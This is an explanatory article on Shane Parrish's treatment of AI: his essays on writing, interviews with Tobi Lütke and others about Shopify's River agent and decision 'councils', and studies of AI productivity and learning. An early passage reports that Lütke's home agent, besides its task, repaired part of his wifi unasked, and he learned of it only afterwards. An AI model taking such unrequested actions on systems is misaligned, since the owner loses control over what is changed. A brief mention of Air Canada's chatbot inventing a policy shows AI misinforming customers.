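# Shane Parrish on artificial intelligence: mental models, judgment and risk

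## Who is Shane Parrish, and where does he talk about AI?

Shane Parrish is a Canadian writer and podcaster who focuses on how people make decisions. He runs the website Farnam Street, sends out its Sunday newsletter, *Brain Food*, and hosts *The Knowledge Project*, a podcast of long conversations, mostly with founders, investors and authors. He also wrote the bestseller *Clear Thinking* and the series *The Great Mental Models*. He previously worked in intelligence, and the podcaster Chris Williamson introduces him in *#714* as a former operative of a Canadian agency. Although he is not an AI researcher, he is relevant to the subject because of his guests, who since 2025 have included a co-founder of OpenAI, the chief executive of Shopify and several large investors, and his audience, which he puts at over a million people.

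Parrish started the Farnam Street website while studying for an MBA. In *Shane Parrish on Mental Models, Decision Making, Charlie Munger, Farnam Street*, an interview republished on his site, he recalls that his courses rewarded regurgitation, so he spent his homework time reading the original papers of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who catalogued common errors in human judgment. He kept the site for his own use and expected nobody to find it. Its first web address was the zip code of Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company that Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger built in Omaha, Nebraska. The site is now named after the company's street. In Farnam Street's *Start Here*, Parrish writes that he learned more from studying Buffett and Munger than from his degree.

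"I don't come up with almost anything that's original," Parrish told an interviewer, and what his site offers, according to its motto, is the best of what other people have already figured out. Much of what he publishes is someone else's idea that he thought worth passing on, so his own opinion of AI is hard to isolate.

### His vocabulary

A mental model is a simplified account of how something works that a person uses to reason about new cases. For example, engineers apply a margin of safety when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect, and a traveler can apply the same model by leaving early for the airport. Parrish compares models to a carpenter's tools. Nobody can build a house with only a hammer, so he wants people to learn the big ideas of several disciplines and how to use each one.

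Second-order thinking means asking what follows from the first result of a decision, and what follows from that. Parrish's shorthand is "and then what?" In an interview, he gives the example of a salesman whose charts show that a software program will lower a company's costs and raise its profits. The company buys the program, and the salesman then tells its competitors about the sale. If they buy it too, everyone's costs fall, and the first company may have to pass much of its saving on to customers through lower prices. How much it keeps depends on the business it is in. The example would apply equally to AI software. The interview is undated, but its references place it in the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT.

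An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes some behaviour more likely. For example, a waiter who keeps his own tips has a reason to be friendly. Parrish thinks many organisations get incentives badly wrong. To show this, he asks how one would design a terrible scheme on purpose, and points out that many real schemes look like the result. The terrible scheme would be too complicated for anyone to understand, measure individuals and ignore the team, pay a yearly bonus of perhaps 5% of salary, and let people game the rules.

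Leverage is anything that lets the same human effort produce more, such as staff, capital, software or AI. A baker with an electric mixer can make more dough in a morning than one with a spoon.

Judgment is choosing well among options when no rule or calculation settles the choice, such as between two jobs that pay the same but are in different cities. In *Start Here*, Farnam Street's introduction for new readers, Parrish calls it a learnable skill rather than a gift. One way to learn it is to keep a decision journal. Before the outcome is known, the decision-maker writes down the reasons for the choice, the outcomes that seem possible and how likely each one seems. Parrish has found it humbling to compare the entry with what happened.

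Parrish's guests also use the term "AI agent", which means an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. Tobi Lütke, co-founder and chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, gives an example from his home in the transcript on Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke* page. After a power cut, his agent needed a computer in the house that had gone down. It identified the machine, started it remotely with a network signal, finished its task and also repaired part of the wifi. Lütke learned about this from a voice message the next morning.

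Parrish acknowledges the limits of his models. He calls them maps, and says every useful map leaves something out, since one at a scale of one foot to one foot would be no use to anyone. Company dashboards and accounts also leave things out. Managers can game the figures, temporary good conditions can flatter them, and many companies look their best on paper just before they decline. A model also works in some situations and fails in others, and part of the skill is knowing which.

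His best illustration comes from 2013, when he was consulting on innovation and found executives everywhere proposing to copy Google, which let staff spend 20% of their time on their own ideas. He could think of two prominent companies that had done this, Google and 3M, and Google was then only about 15 years old. Nobody could tell him whether the practice worked by itself or only inside Google's culture. The person who suggested it had little reason to find out, since the idea sounded good and the boss was unlikely to hold anyone to the result. The same objection applies to much of Parrish's AI material, in which one successful founder describes what works at one company.

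### The AI material

Parrish has published little on AI under his own name. The main pieces are two short essays about why people should keep writing when software can do it for them. The first, Farnam Street's *The Surprising Reason Writing Remains Essential in an AI-Driven World*, is undated, but Farnam Street's *No. 515* (2023), the newsletter of 12 March, quotes it, so he had written it within four months of ChatGPT's release. The second, Farnam Street's *Writing to Think*, starts from his son's wish to have AI write a school essay. Farnam Street's *Brain Food* (2023) ran an extract on 26 November.

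The rest is interviews. Parrish's *Josh Wolfe* (2025) is an episode with the co-founder of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, which lists it under 4 March 2025. Parrish announced the Benedict Evans episode to his readers in Farnam Street's *The Right Time to Read* (2025). The date of the Brockman episode comes from the podcast app Metacast's listing of Parrish's *The Knowledge Project*, and the date of the latest Lütke episode comes from another outside index, Summify's *The Knowledge Project*. Lütke had already appeared on episodes 41 and 152, according to Farnam Street's *Tobi Lütke* page for episode 152, so the 2026 conversation is his third.

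| Date | Item | Whose views it mainly holds |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Essay: *The Surprising Reason Writing Remains Essential in an AI-Driven World* | Parrish |
| November 2023 | Essay: *Writing to Think* | Parrish |
| March 2025 | Podcast | Josh Wolfe, co-founder of Lux Capital |
| April 2025 | Podcast | Bret Taylor, chairman of OpenAI and co-founder of Sierra, which makes AI agents |
| September 2025 | Podcast | Benedict Evans, technology analyst |
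| April 2026 | Podcast | Greg Brockman, co-founder of OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Podcast | Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify |

Several episodes not in the table also deal with AI. In October 2025 the forensic accountant Anthony Scilipoti compared the AI boom with earlier market bubbles. Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, was a guest in February 2026. Guests in March included Connor Teskey of the asset manager Brookfield, in an episode with "AI Bubble" in its title, and Joe Liemandt, whose Alpha School gives pupils two hours a day of AI-driven lessons. Winston Weinberg, whose company Harvey sells AI to lawyers, appeared in May. None of the four episodes that Summify lists after Lütke's, up to 10 November 2026, has AI in its title.

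*Brain Food* adds little. A typical issue has a few aphorisms by Parrish, some quotations and a notice for the podcast. In the 3 May issue, Farnam Street's *Tighter Edits* (2026), he recommends the Brockman interview for, among other things, "what's going to happen to your job", but doesn't say what he thought of the answer.

### Telling the host from the guest

The two essays are the most reliable source for Parrish's views, since he argues in his own voice there, but they make the same argument and so aren't independent evidence. Both contain the same sentence about how people discover through writing that they don't understand something, both use the same quotation from the essayist Paul Graham, and both end by claiming that clear thinking will become more valuable. A note under the first says that he modelled it on a Graham essay about reading. The argument dates from 2023 and deals with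 AI that writes homework and emails, not software that repairs the wifi overnight.

Parrish's questions are weaker evidence of his views, because they show what he thinks needs an answer but usually not which answer he would give. An enthusiast or a sceptic could have asked Lütke, as he did, "Has AI made anything worse internally?" Some questions do hint at his view. He also asked whether repeated exposure to AI "slop", meaning careless machine-made text, affects people's taste, and he probably wouldn't have asked that if he thought the idea was silly.

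Parrish sometimes makes assertions instead of asking questions. He told Lütke that the essays his children write in class, without devices, read like AI's, and he concluded that the tools are changing how people write and think. This is his own view, and the only evidence he gives for it comes from his family. A little later in the same conversation he objected, citing Kahneman, that good intuition needs a lot of practice, a stable environment and rapid feedback.

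The lists of lessons on the episode pages report the guest's views. Most lines on the latest Farnam Street page for Lütke are in quotation marks and are plainly his. A few have no quotation marks, including one to the effect that most real value hides in things that are hard to measure. It appears among Lütke's remarks on metrics, so it is safer to read it as the site's summary of his views, though it sounds like a *Brain Food* aphorism and could easily be mistaken for Parrish's.

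Titles and announcements are the weakest evidence of Parrish's views, even when he signs them. In September 2025 Farnam Street's newsletter praised Evans for taking on "the AI hype machine". Seven months later, the title of the Brockman episode included the words "AI Goes Parabolic!" It is much more likely that each line was written to promote an episode than that Parrish changed his mind in between.

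The free material also overrepresents the guests' views, because Parrish's reflections at the end of episodes are for paying members. Those reflections are probably where he says most directly whether a guest convinced him, so his silence after a bold claim on the public feed doesn't show that he agrees with it. Farnam Street's *Timeless Wisdom for Work and Life*, the site's home page, also lists hand-edited transcripts among the benefits of paid membership. The 2026 Lütke transcript is open to everyone, with a warning that it may contain errors, but members get a longer version of the conversation.

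### His interests

Parrish is an investor as well as a writer. He was once involved with a small investment adviser in Massachusetts, and he now has a firm, Syrus Partners, which advertises at the foot of Farnam Street's pages that it buys businesses. The latest Farnam Street page for Lütke carries a notice that "Shane and guests may hold positions in assets discussed". The notice doesn't name the assets, so a listener can't tell whether Parrish owns shares in Shopify or in any AI company. The guests' stakes are easier to see, because Brockman helped to found the company he discusses and Lütke runs Shopify. The site also sells sponsorship and earns commissions on books through Amazon.

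None of this shows that money has influenced what Parrish says about AI, and his guest list doesn't look like a promoter's, since Evans and Scilipoti both came on to express doubts about the boom. Two other incentives seem more likely to matter. A podcast of this kind depends on the goodwill of prominent people, some of whom return, which gives any host a reason to let a weak answer pass. Parrish also sells books, a membership and courses that promise clearer thinking, so the forecast that best suits his business is that clear thinking will be worth more. That is the one forecast about AI he has made at length in his own name, and he may well be right.

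## What do Parrish's interviews say AI does for individuals and firms?

The September 2026 episode with Lütke covers this question most fully, because Parrish spent much of it asking how Shopify uses AI and what had gone wrong. Lütke says very few people at Shopify still write code directly. An engineer often has 10 to 50 copies of an agent running at once, so the developers' computers need more memory. Engineers now mostly decide what to ask for and check the results.

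### River

River is Shopify's in-house AI agent. It works inside Slack, the chat program that about 7,000 Shopify staff share, and it can read the company's code, run tests and query data. Staff mention River in a channel to ask a question or request a change. If they request a change, River writes a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues review before anyone merges it. In the Farnam Street transcript, Lütke estimates that "probably up to about 50%" of Shopify's pull requests now start in these conversations.

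The written figures from earlier in the year are lower. In *Learning on the Shop floor*, a memo sent to staff in May, Lütke (2026) put River's share of merged pull requests at about one in eight. Shopify's *Under the river*, a slightly later account by its engineers, gives the same share and counts 59,918 River sessions and 3,536 merged pull requests in 30 days. That is one merged pull request for every 17 sessions, so people presumably use River mostly to look things up. The 50% covers changes that begin in chat, whereas the one in eight covers changes that River helped to write and colleagues accepted, and River's use was growing quickly. Still, the lower figure is safer to quote because Lütke gave the 50% off the cuff.

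Parrish asked why River does everything in the open. Lütke answered that most of his staff work remotely and had lost what he calls osmosis learning. When Shopify worked from one office, it mixed junior and senior engineers in groups of five to eight so that the juniors would learn from the seniors. River doesn't answer direct messages, so anyone at the company can watch anyone else use it. In the memo, a support engineer sees a colleague get River to find the right log query, and does the same the next day. Lütke admits that working in the open felt odd at first. It may also put some people off, since beginners have to ask basic questions where the chief executive can read them.

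Some evidence from outside the interviews supports the idea that people take up these tools by watching others. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed software engineers at Microsoft, where all three work, as the company introduced a coding agent. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were 216% higher if more than a quarter of their colleagues under the same second-level manager had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. The odds of sticking with it were only 66% higher. Teams that do similar work might have adopted the agent together anyway, and the researchers did not measure whether watching made anyone better at using it.

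River also reviews its own work overnight, a process Lütke calls "dreaming". The system gives River the day's conversations and prompts it to identify what went well, what went badly and whether better instructions would have helped. River saves its answers in text files, and the system loads the relevant ones at the start of later sessions, depending on who is asking and in which channel. Parrish asked whether this was like post-training, the extra training that developers give a model after its first, general training. The two are only loosely alike, because dreaming doesn't change the model itself.

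People write some of those notes too. In his memo, Lütke credits the notes with raising the share of River's pull requests that colleagues accepted from 36% to 77% in two months, with no change of model. Some of the rise could have come from staff learning which jobs not to give River. River's difficulties can also be useful. It had been spending half an hour at the end of each task working out which tests to run, so Shopify built a command that picks them automatically, which human engineers can use too.

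### The council

Parrish said that people already understand how agents help with coding, and asked how Lütke uses them for strategic and ambiguous decisions. For the most important ones, Lütke has his personal agent assemble what he calls a council:

1. The agent sets up five or six expert roles. One looks at the data, another reads research papers, and others take the business and engineering views.
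2. It runs every role on models from several companies. Lütke named Grok, ChatGPT, Opus and perhaps Kimi, and six roles on four models would make 24 reports.
3. The agent picks models at random to combine the reports.
4. The best model available, at that time Anthropic's Fable, reads everything and writes a conclusion. The evidence stays in files that Lütke can check.
5. Lütke makes the decision, since in his view a machine can't take responsibility for one.

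He puts the cost at $15 to $20 and half an hour, for work that would take him a month.

Using several companies' models protects Lütke from the quirks of any one of them, but less than consulting 24 human experts would, because the models have learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistake. Lütke seems to know this, since he recently added a Meta model to his daily rotation on the grounds that it had learned from different text. Wolfe also puts the same question to several models, according to Parrish's episode page, but he looks for where their answers differ, hoping to find a view that other people have missed. The council's last two rounds of summarising could easily remove those differences.

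Parrish interpreted Lütke's remarks to mean that the best use of AI "is really expanding your context window personally". A context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once. If somebody asks a model about a contract but leaves out a page, the model can't use that page. People who work with these systems therefore spend much of their effort choosing what to put in the window. Lütke likes to call this skill "context engineering", according to a post quoted on Willison's software blog (2026). Parrish reversed the roles, so that the AI gathers what the person needs to have in mind, and Lütke agreed, replying "Exactly".

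This is one of the few places in the interview where Parrish says directly what he thinks AI is good for, and he makes only a modest claim about research, not decisions. He doesn't mention that the council has to shorten the material to fit Lütke's memory and that a model chooses what to drop, so his own warning about maps applies to the shortened version.

The example below uses illustrative numbers, not Shopify's. It assumes that a month's research takes 160 hours and that Lütke needs two hours to read and weigh the result either way.

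| | Research | Reading the result | Total | Reading as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 160 hours | 2 hours | 162 hours | about 1% |
| With the council | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 80% |

The research is 320 times faster, but the whole decision is only about 65 times faster because the reading still takes two hours. A council that worked instantly would save only another half hour. Going any faster than that would mean reading less, or less carefully, and five councils in a day would mean ten hours of reading.

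Comparing the council to a month of work also overstates the time saved, because few chief executives would spend that long on one question. Without the council, Lütke would probably have decided with less research, so his gain would be a better-informed decision rather than 160 free hours. That gain is harder to check, and he gave Parrish no example of a decision that the council had improved. Lütke could easily test for it with Parrish's decision journal by making one entry before running the council and another after reading its report.

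His programming provides better evidence. In March 2026 he used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, open-source software he first wrote in 2005. Willison says the agent ran around 120 experiments and made Liquid 53% faster on benchmarks, even though hundreds of people had already worked on the code over 20 years. Unlike a strategic decision, each change could be tested automatically. Willison points out that the work depended on having 974 automated tests, which showed at once whether a change had broken anything.

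### Slop grenades

When Parrish asked what AI had made worse, Lütke said that lazy work used to produce too little output and now produces too much. For example, someone tells an agent to make a change, approves the result without reading it and leaves colleagues to find out that it looks wrong. Or someone uses AI to expand a simple point into a long email, which the recipient then uses AI to shorten. At Shopify they call these "slop grenades". "You're just letting AI do the work for you," Parrish commented, though Osmonbekov (2026) attributes that line to Lütke in the Fortune article *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*.

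Parrish's question "and then what?" applies well here. At first, AI lets people produce a document or a code change with almost no time and effort. The work of checking it hasn't fallen nearly as much, and the sender can now leave that work to someone else. Each sender saves an hour, but the company may still lose time overall. Recipients then start to skim, or to distrust certain colleagues.

Osmonbekov reports a 2026 survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, which call the same thing "workslop". In the survey, 53% of respondents admitted sending it and 38% said they had received it. Recipients estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it, up from two hours in the previous year's survey, and 36% of them wanted to avoid working with the sender again. These are people's own estimates, and 3.4 hours is about 2% of a working month, so on this evidence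 workslop is a nuisance and doesn't cancel a large gain. More people admit to sending it than notice receiving it, though, which suggests that some of it goes unnoticed.

The survey also found that workslop was more common where employers encouraged the use of AI. At Shopify, Lütke went beyond encouragement in an April 2025 memo that Willison quotes. He made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone" and announced that performance reviews would include questions about it. Parrish's thinking about incentives would suggest that staff who know their boss is looking for AI use will supply it whether or not it helps. In the public episode, he didn't ask Lütke whether the policy might lead to workslop.

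### Incentives inside firms

Parrish and Lütke discussed executives' incentives at length. Lütke doesn't think executives are short-sighted by nature. They need to show regular progress to keep their jobs, and he says the system rewards them with quarterly "attaboys". Rebuilding a whole product for AI might be the best thing a company could do, but it takes a long time and gives executives little to show along the way. A sensible executive with five good options therefore chooses the one that brings in revenue this quarter.

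Parrish said that if he had to demonstrate progress every quarter, he would never "bite the bullet, redesign my product, take a year to get it right". He then went further than Lütke had and asked whether an option that attracts you with visible results is probably not the best one. Lütke said he starts from that position and lets people talk him out of it. He added that the orthodox answer is often correct in regulated areas such as payments.

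The argument is plausible, but it is also very convenient for Lütke, a founder whose job doesn't depend on one quarter's results. His best example is his own profitable online snowboard shop, since every short-term incentive favored running it over turning it into Shopify. Podcasts rarely invite founders who gave up a profitable shop for something that failed, so the example is subject to survivorship bias. A slow project with no feedback feels much the same to the people working on it whether it is visionary or hopeless, and Lütke conceded that a review has to come eventually.

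Bret Taylor talked about how pricing affects a software company's incentives. Companies usually sell software by subscription or licence, and the customer pays whether or not it works. Taylor's company, Sierra, charges only when one of its customer-service agents completes a task, according to Farnam Street's *Bret Taylor*, the site's summary of the episode. This gives Sierra a strong reason to make the agent work. Taylor was still making the case for this pricing a year later in Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents, outcome-based pricing*. But Sequoia Capital's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models ft. Bret Taylor of Sierra* includes the advice that subscriptions sometimes suit customers' purchasing rules better.

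How well pricing by result works depends largely on what counts as completed. In the episode, Taylor brought up Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a bereavement policy that the airline then had to honour. That conversation could have looked like a success at the time, and a vendor paid for each closed case might have been paid for it. Pricing by result works well where both sides can quickly recognise the result, as with a replaced card or a changed booking. It would not help against slop grenades, because a merged change or a sent email also looks finished.

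### Who keeps the gain?

Lütke's council uses models that any competitor can rent for the same $20, so customers may get most of the savings, as in Parrish's example of the software salesman.

According to the episode page's summary, Wolfe thinks a firm's lasting advantage will be data nobody else has, such as hospital records or a drug company's failed experiments. River's accumulated notes about Shopify would be a small example. For people, he thinks the advantage is human connection, because "a person will get the inside joke". He was thinking of a dinner with Kahneman, and of the psychologist Barbara Tversky's remark that when you lose someone, you lose the partner you relive shared memories with. That is a good reason to value other people, but it doesn't show that many people will be able to earn a living from human connection. Wolfe's more practical point is that plumbers and maintenance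 workers are safer than lawyers, because robots still struggle with physical tasks such as folding laundry.

Wolfe also expected companies to cut their programming staff by 10 to 30% while the remaining programmers became 20 to 100 times as productive.

### What independent studies find

Nobody has measured anything like that, and all three guests have a commercial stake in the answer. Lütke's stake is the least obvious, but Shopify builds an agent called Sidekick into the product it sells to shopkeepers.

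Studies of earlier AI assistants found moderate gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites one in which customer-support staff became 14 to 15% more productive on average, and novices 34%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, who completed 26% more tasks.

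The research group METR got a less favorable result in early 2025. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to be careful with any executive's estimate of time saved, including Lütke's estimate of a month.

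That result is now out of date. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The true gain is probably larger, because some developers stayed out of the study or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up and that this kind of experiment has become unreliable. One reason is that many developers now run several agents at once, as Shopify's do, so the time spent on a single task is a poor measure of AI's effect.

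*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company that most closely matches Shopify. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to compare how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use, and the company got close to its target in the tenth month. An executive who judged the programme after one quarter would have seen little of this gain, which supports what Lütke told Parrish about quarterly results.

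Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to the tools. However, their data end in April 2026, and Lütke was using newer models by September. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a smaller effect at Microsoft, which sells one of the agents involved, with about 24% more merged pull requests over four months.

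The change in checking at He and colleagues' company looks a lot like the worked example above. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Engineers didn't have to undo or repair more changes than before, so the lighter checking had done no visible harm by April. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites broader and more worrying data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than their output.

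These studies mostly count pull requests, and so do Shopify's figures for River. River's acceptance rate rose from 36% to 77%, which could mean that its work improved, as Lütke believes, or that reviewers with twice as much to read began approving changes less carefully. Knowing how many of River's changes engineers later had to undo would help show which, but neither Lütke's memo nor his engineers' account gives that number.

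## Why does Parrish expect human judgment to become more valuable?

Parrish himself predicted in 2023 that "clear thinking" will become more valuable as AI spreads, but the prediction about judgment is Lütke's. When Parrish asked him in 2026 which skills would be worth more in ten years, Lütke named judgment and taste, the ability to recognise quality that is hard to measure. The two men probably mean much the same ability, but Parrish bases his prediction on how people learn, and Lütke bases his mostly on who is accountable for a decision.

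### The essay on writing

The Farnam Street essay takes about two minutes to read and doesn't number its premises, but it has five:

1. Writing about a subject shows you what you don't understand, and helps you work it out.
2. Writing well means compressing an idea so that the insight stays and the junk goes, and telling them apart takes thought.
3. AI gives everyone average writing on demand, so every organisation starts to communicate like a big one, with many words and little content.
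4. This tempts people to outsource their thinking as well.
5. People who keep thinking for themselves earn disproportionate rewards, because hard problems still need someone who understands them deeply.

The premises about understanding and compression concern learning, while those about easy writing and rewards concern scarcity. The temptation to outsource connects the two. Either set of premises could be wrong even if the other is right. AI won't create a shortage of clear thinkers if people learn just as well with it. If they learn less, clear thinkers will become rarer, but they will earn more only if somebody still needs them.

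Paul Graham, an essayist whom Parrish quotes, made a similar argument at least a year and a half later. In *Writes and Write-Nots*, Graham (2024) predicts that within a couple of decades few people will be able to write, which will leave a world of "thinks and think-nots". He compares writing to physical strength, which most people used to get from their jobs and now get only if they choose to exercise. The comparison supports the claim about learning but weakens the claim about scarcity. Strong people are presumably rarer than they were, but few employers pay extra for them, because machines do the lifting. Parrish's scarcity claim holds only if clear thinking, unlike strength, becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer.

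### Do people learn less when AI writes for them?

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) explains that it may free students to explore ideas, but they may also miss the hard work that learning takes.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, using almost exactly the task Parrish had in mind. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and returned about a week later for another test and a new essay, again without AI. Nobody had told them about these extra assessments.

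Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). They had also spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Taken at face value, these results count against Parrish's view, because the students who wrote less learned more.

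The results look more favorable to Parrish's view when Contractor and Reyes group the AI users by what they asked ChatGPT to do. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Use of ChatGPT | Share of AI users | First essay, with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later |
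|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to explain things | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| To explain and to write | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Mainly to write | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who let ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they showed no benefit from it. These students were only 9% of users, about half a dozen people in a trial this size, and they chose how to use the tool, so they may have cared less about the topic. Most of the later differences in the table are too imprecise to rely on.

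The trial has other problems. Students with AI access broke the rules more often on the first test, and the researchers estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain on it. Nobody broke the rules a week later. Everyone also had the same 35 minutes, whereas a student at home can let AI finish the homework and do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the harm to exam scores fell mostly on those who finished their homework fastest.

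Experiments that steer students towards one use or the other are better evidence, because the students don't choose how they use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these experiments, which used methods such as a prompt that makes the AI withhold answers. In four, steering students towards using AI as a tutor raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

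In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported for Education Week on a Stanford review that reaches a similar conclusion. The review, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which gave strong evidence of cause and effect. AI seemed better for learning when students used it to understand material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently.

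One study in the review looked at how students ordinarily used an online maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, they began to spend less time on text practice problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems, as one would expect if they had been skipping the practice.

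Most of the papers in the collection are preprints, and many of the studies took place in universities. The learning gains that lasted were followed for three days to a week. The Middlebury trial is one of the review's 52, so the two aren't independent. Sawchuk (2026) reports in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* that a new review found several of the more enthusiastic summaries deeply flawed.

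Parrish is therefore probably right that people who let AI write for them learn less. He goes too far when he says such tools "won't help you learn to think or understand a problem with deep fluency", because students who ask for explanations often do understand more. Writing and questioning a patient tutor both seem to be good ways of working out what you don't know. None of these studies measures whether people think more clearly after five years of either.

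The results for working adults are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did on their own, but not the work of junior ones. In another, developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test they took without AI.

On the temptation to outsource, Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. Someone can delegate a task and still think hard about the result, so this doesn't show that they had stopped thinking. More people evidently have AI write for them than admit it. At Middlebury, chat logs show that 29% of students with access had ChatGPT draft text for them, while only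 17% reported doing so.

### The handwritten essays

Parrish later told Lütke that his children's handwritten essays read like AI writing. If he is right, people who do their own writing don't entirely escape the effects of AI tools, although his essay on writing assumes they do.

Lütke had just told him, in the Farnam Street transcript, that he now says "load-bearing" more often because Claude uses it so much. There is a little evidence beyond these anecdotes. In the Middlebury trial, a detector classified 6.6% of the text by students without AI access as machine-written. Contractor and Reyes attribute this to some mixture of cheating, false alarms and students whose natural style resembles AI's, and they cite research suggesting that people increasingly say the words that language models use especially often.

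The resemblance could also exist because chatbots picked up the style from people. Language models learned from human prose, and schools were teaching the tidy essay with an introduction, three points and a conclusion long before ChatGPT. Parrish also moved quickly from the tools changing "how we write" to changing "how we think". His example only covers the first, since a child can work out an idea properly and still phrase it like a chatbot.

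### When can people trust their intuition?

If people are going to earn a premium for judgment, it matters which decisions they are good at. Lütke told Parrish that taste comes from enormous amounts of practice, and that intuition is "judgment at an instant". Parrish objected that, according to Kahneman, intuition needs a lot of repetition, the same environment and rapid feedback, and added, "but those don't exist". Lütke asked why the feedback had to be rapid, and Parrish said it was so that you can correct course. Lütke replied that you need that to succeed, but not to have an intuition, and that intuition is most valuable when no direct feedback is available.

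Parrish had the research nearly right. It comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article that Kahneman wrote with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options. The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. In a passage that the blogger gaddeswarup (2011) quotes, they add that this learning takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

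Parrish's phrase "same environment" is slightly imprecise, because the environment has to be regular but can still be uncertain. Forecasting the price of a single stock doesn't qualify, but poker does, because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances even though luck decides many hands.

These are conditions for *skilled* intuition, and anybody can have a strong hunch without them. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

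So Parrish was talking about when people can trust intuition, and Lütke about when they need it. Both can be right, in which case leaders rely on intuition most where they have the least reason to trust it. Collins makes this point about mergers in *Expertise*. Even if good mergers had recognisable signs, few managers go through enough mergers, with clear enough results, to learn them.

Lütke's own example supports Parrish. He said chess masters look at a move because it seems beautiful, and Kahneman and Klein likewise describe masters recognising 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. But strong players build that collection over a decade of serious play, and they soon learn whether they won each game. A founder making a ten-year bet on one company gets no comparable practice or feedback. Parrish did not press the point. He said he had never heard anybody make Lütke's argument, and they moved on to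 executives' incentives.

### Can AI acquire judgment?

In his essay, Parrish calls what AI supplies "common thinking". That was a fair description in early 2023, but his forecast depends on it remaining true. Research in psychology, Kahneman's field, gives some reason for doubt. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case.

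In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their personality tests, then built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a formula, people often give different answers to the same case on different days.

In *Taste Is Not a Moat*, Shrivu Shankar (2026), who builds software with AI, describes something similar happening to taste. Shankar argues that taste is "alpha" rather than a moat. In business jargon, a moat is an advantage that lasts, while alpha is what an investor earns above the market's return, and it shrinks as others copy the strategy. A designer's eye is worth paying for only to the extent that it beats what AI produces by default, and the default keeps improving, so a designer can lose her edge without getting any worse.

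He also describes how people speed this up. He has an AI show him pairs of headlines or layouts and ask which he prefers and why. After 10 to 15 rounds, it writes a reusable summary of his taste. The work he makes this way does well. People click on it and copy it, and the next generation of models learns from the result. His essay is mostly argument and personal experience, and he admits he spends a lot of time among AI enthusiasts in San Francisco.

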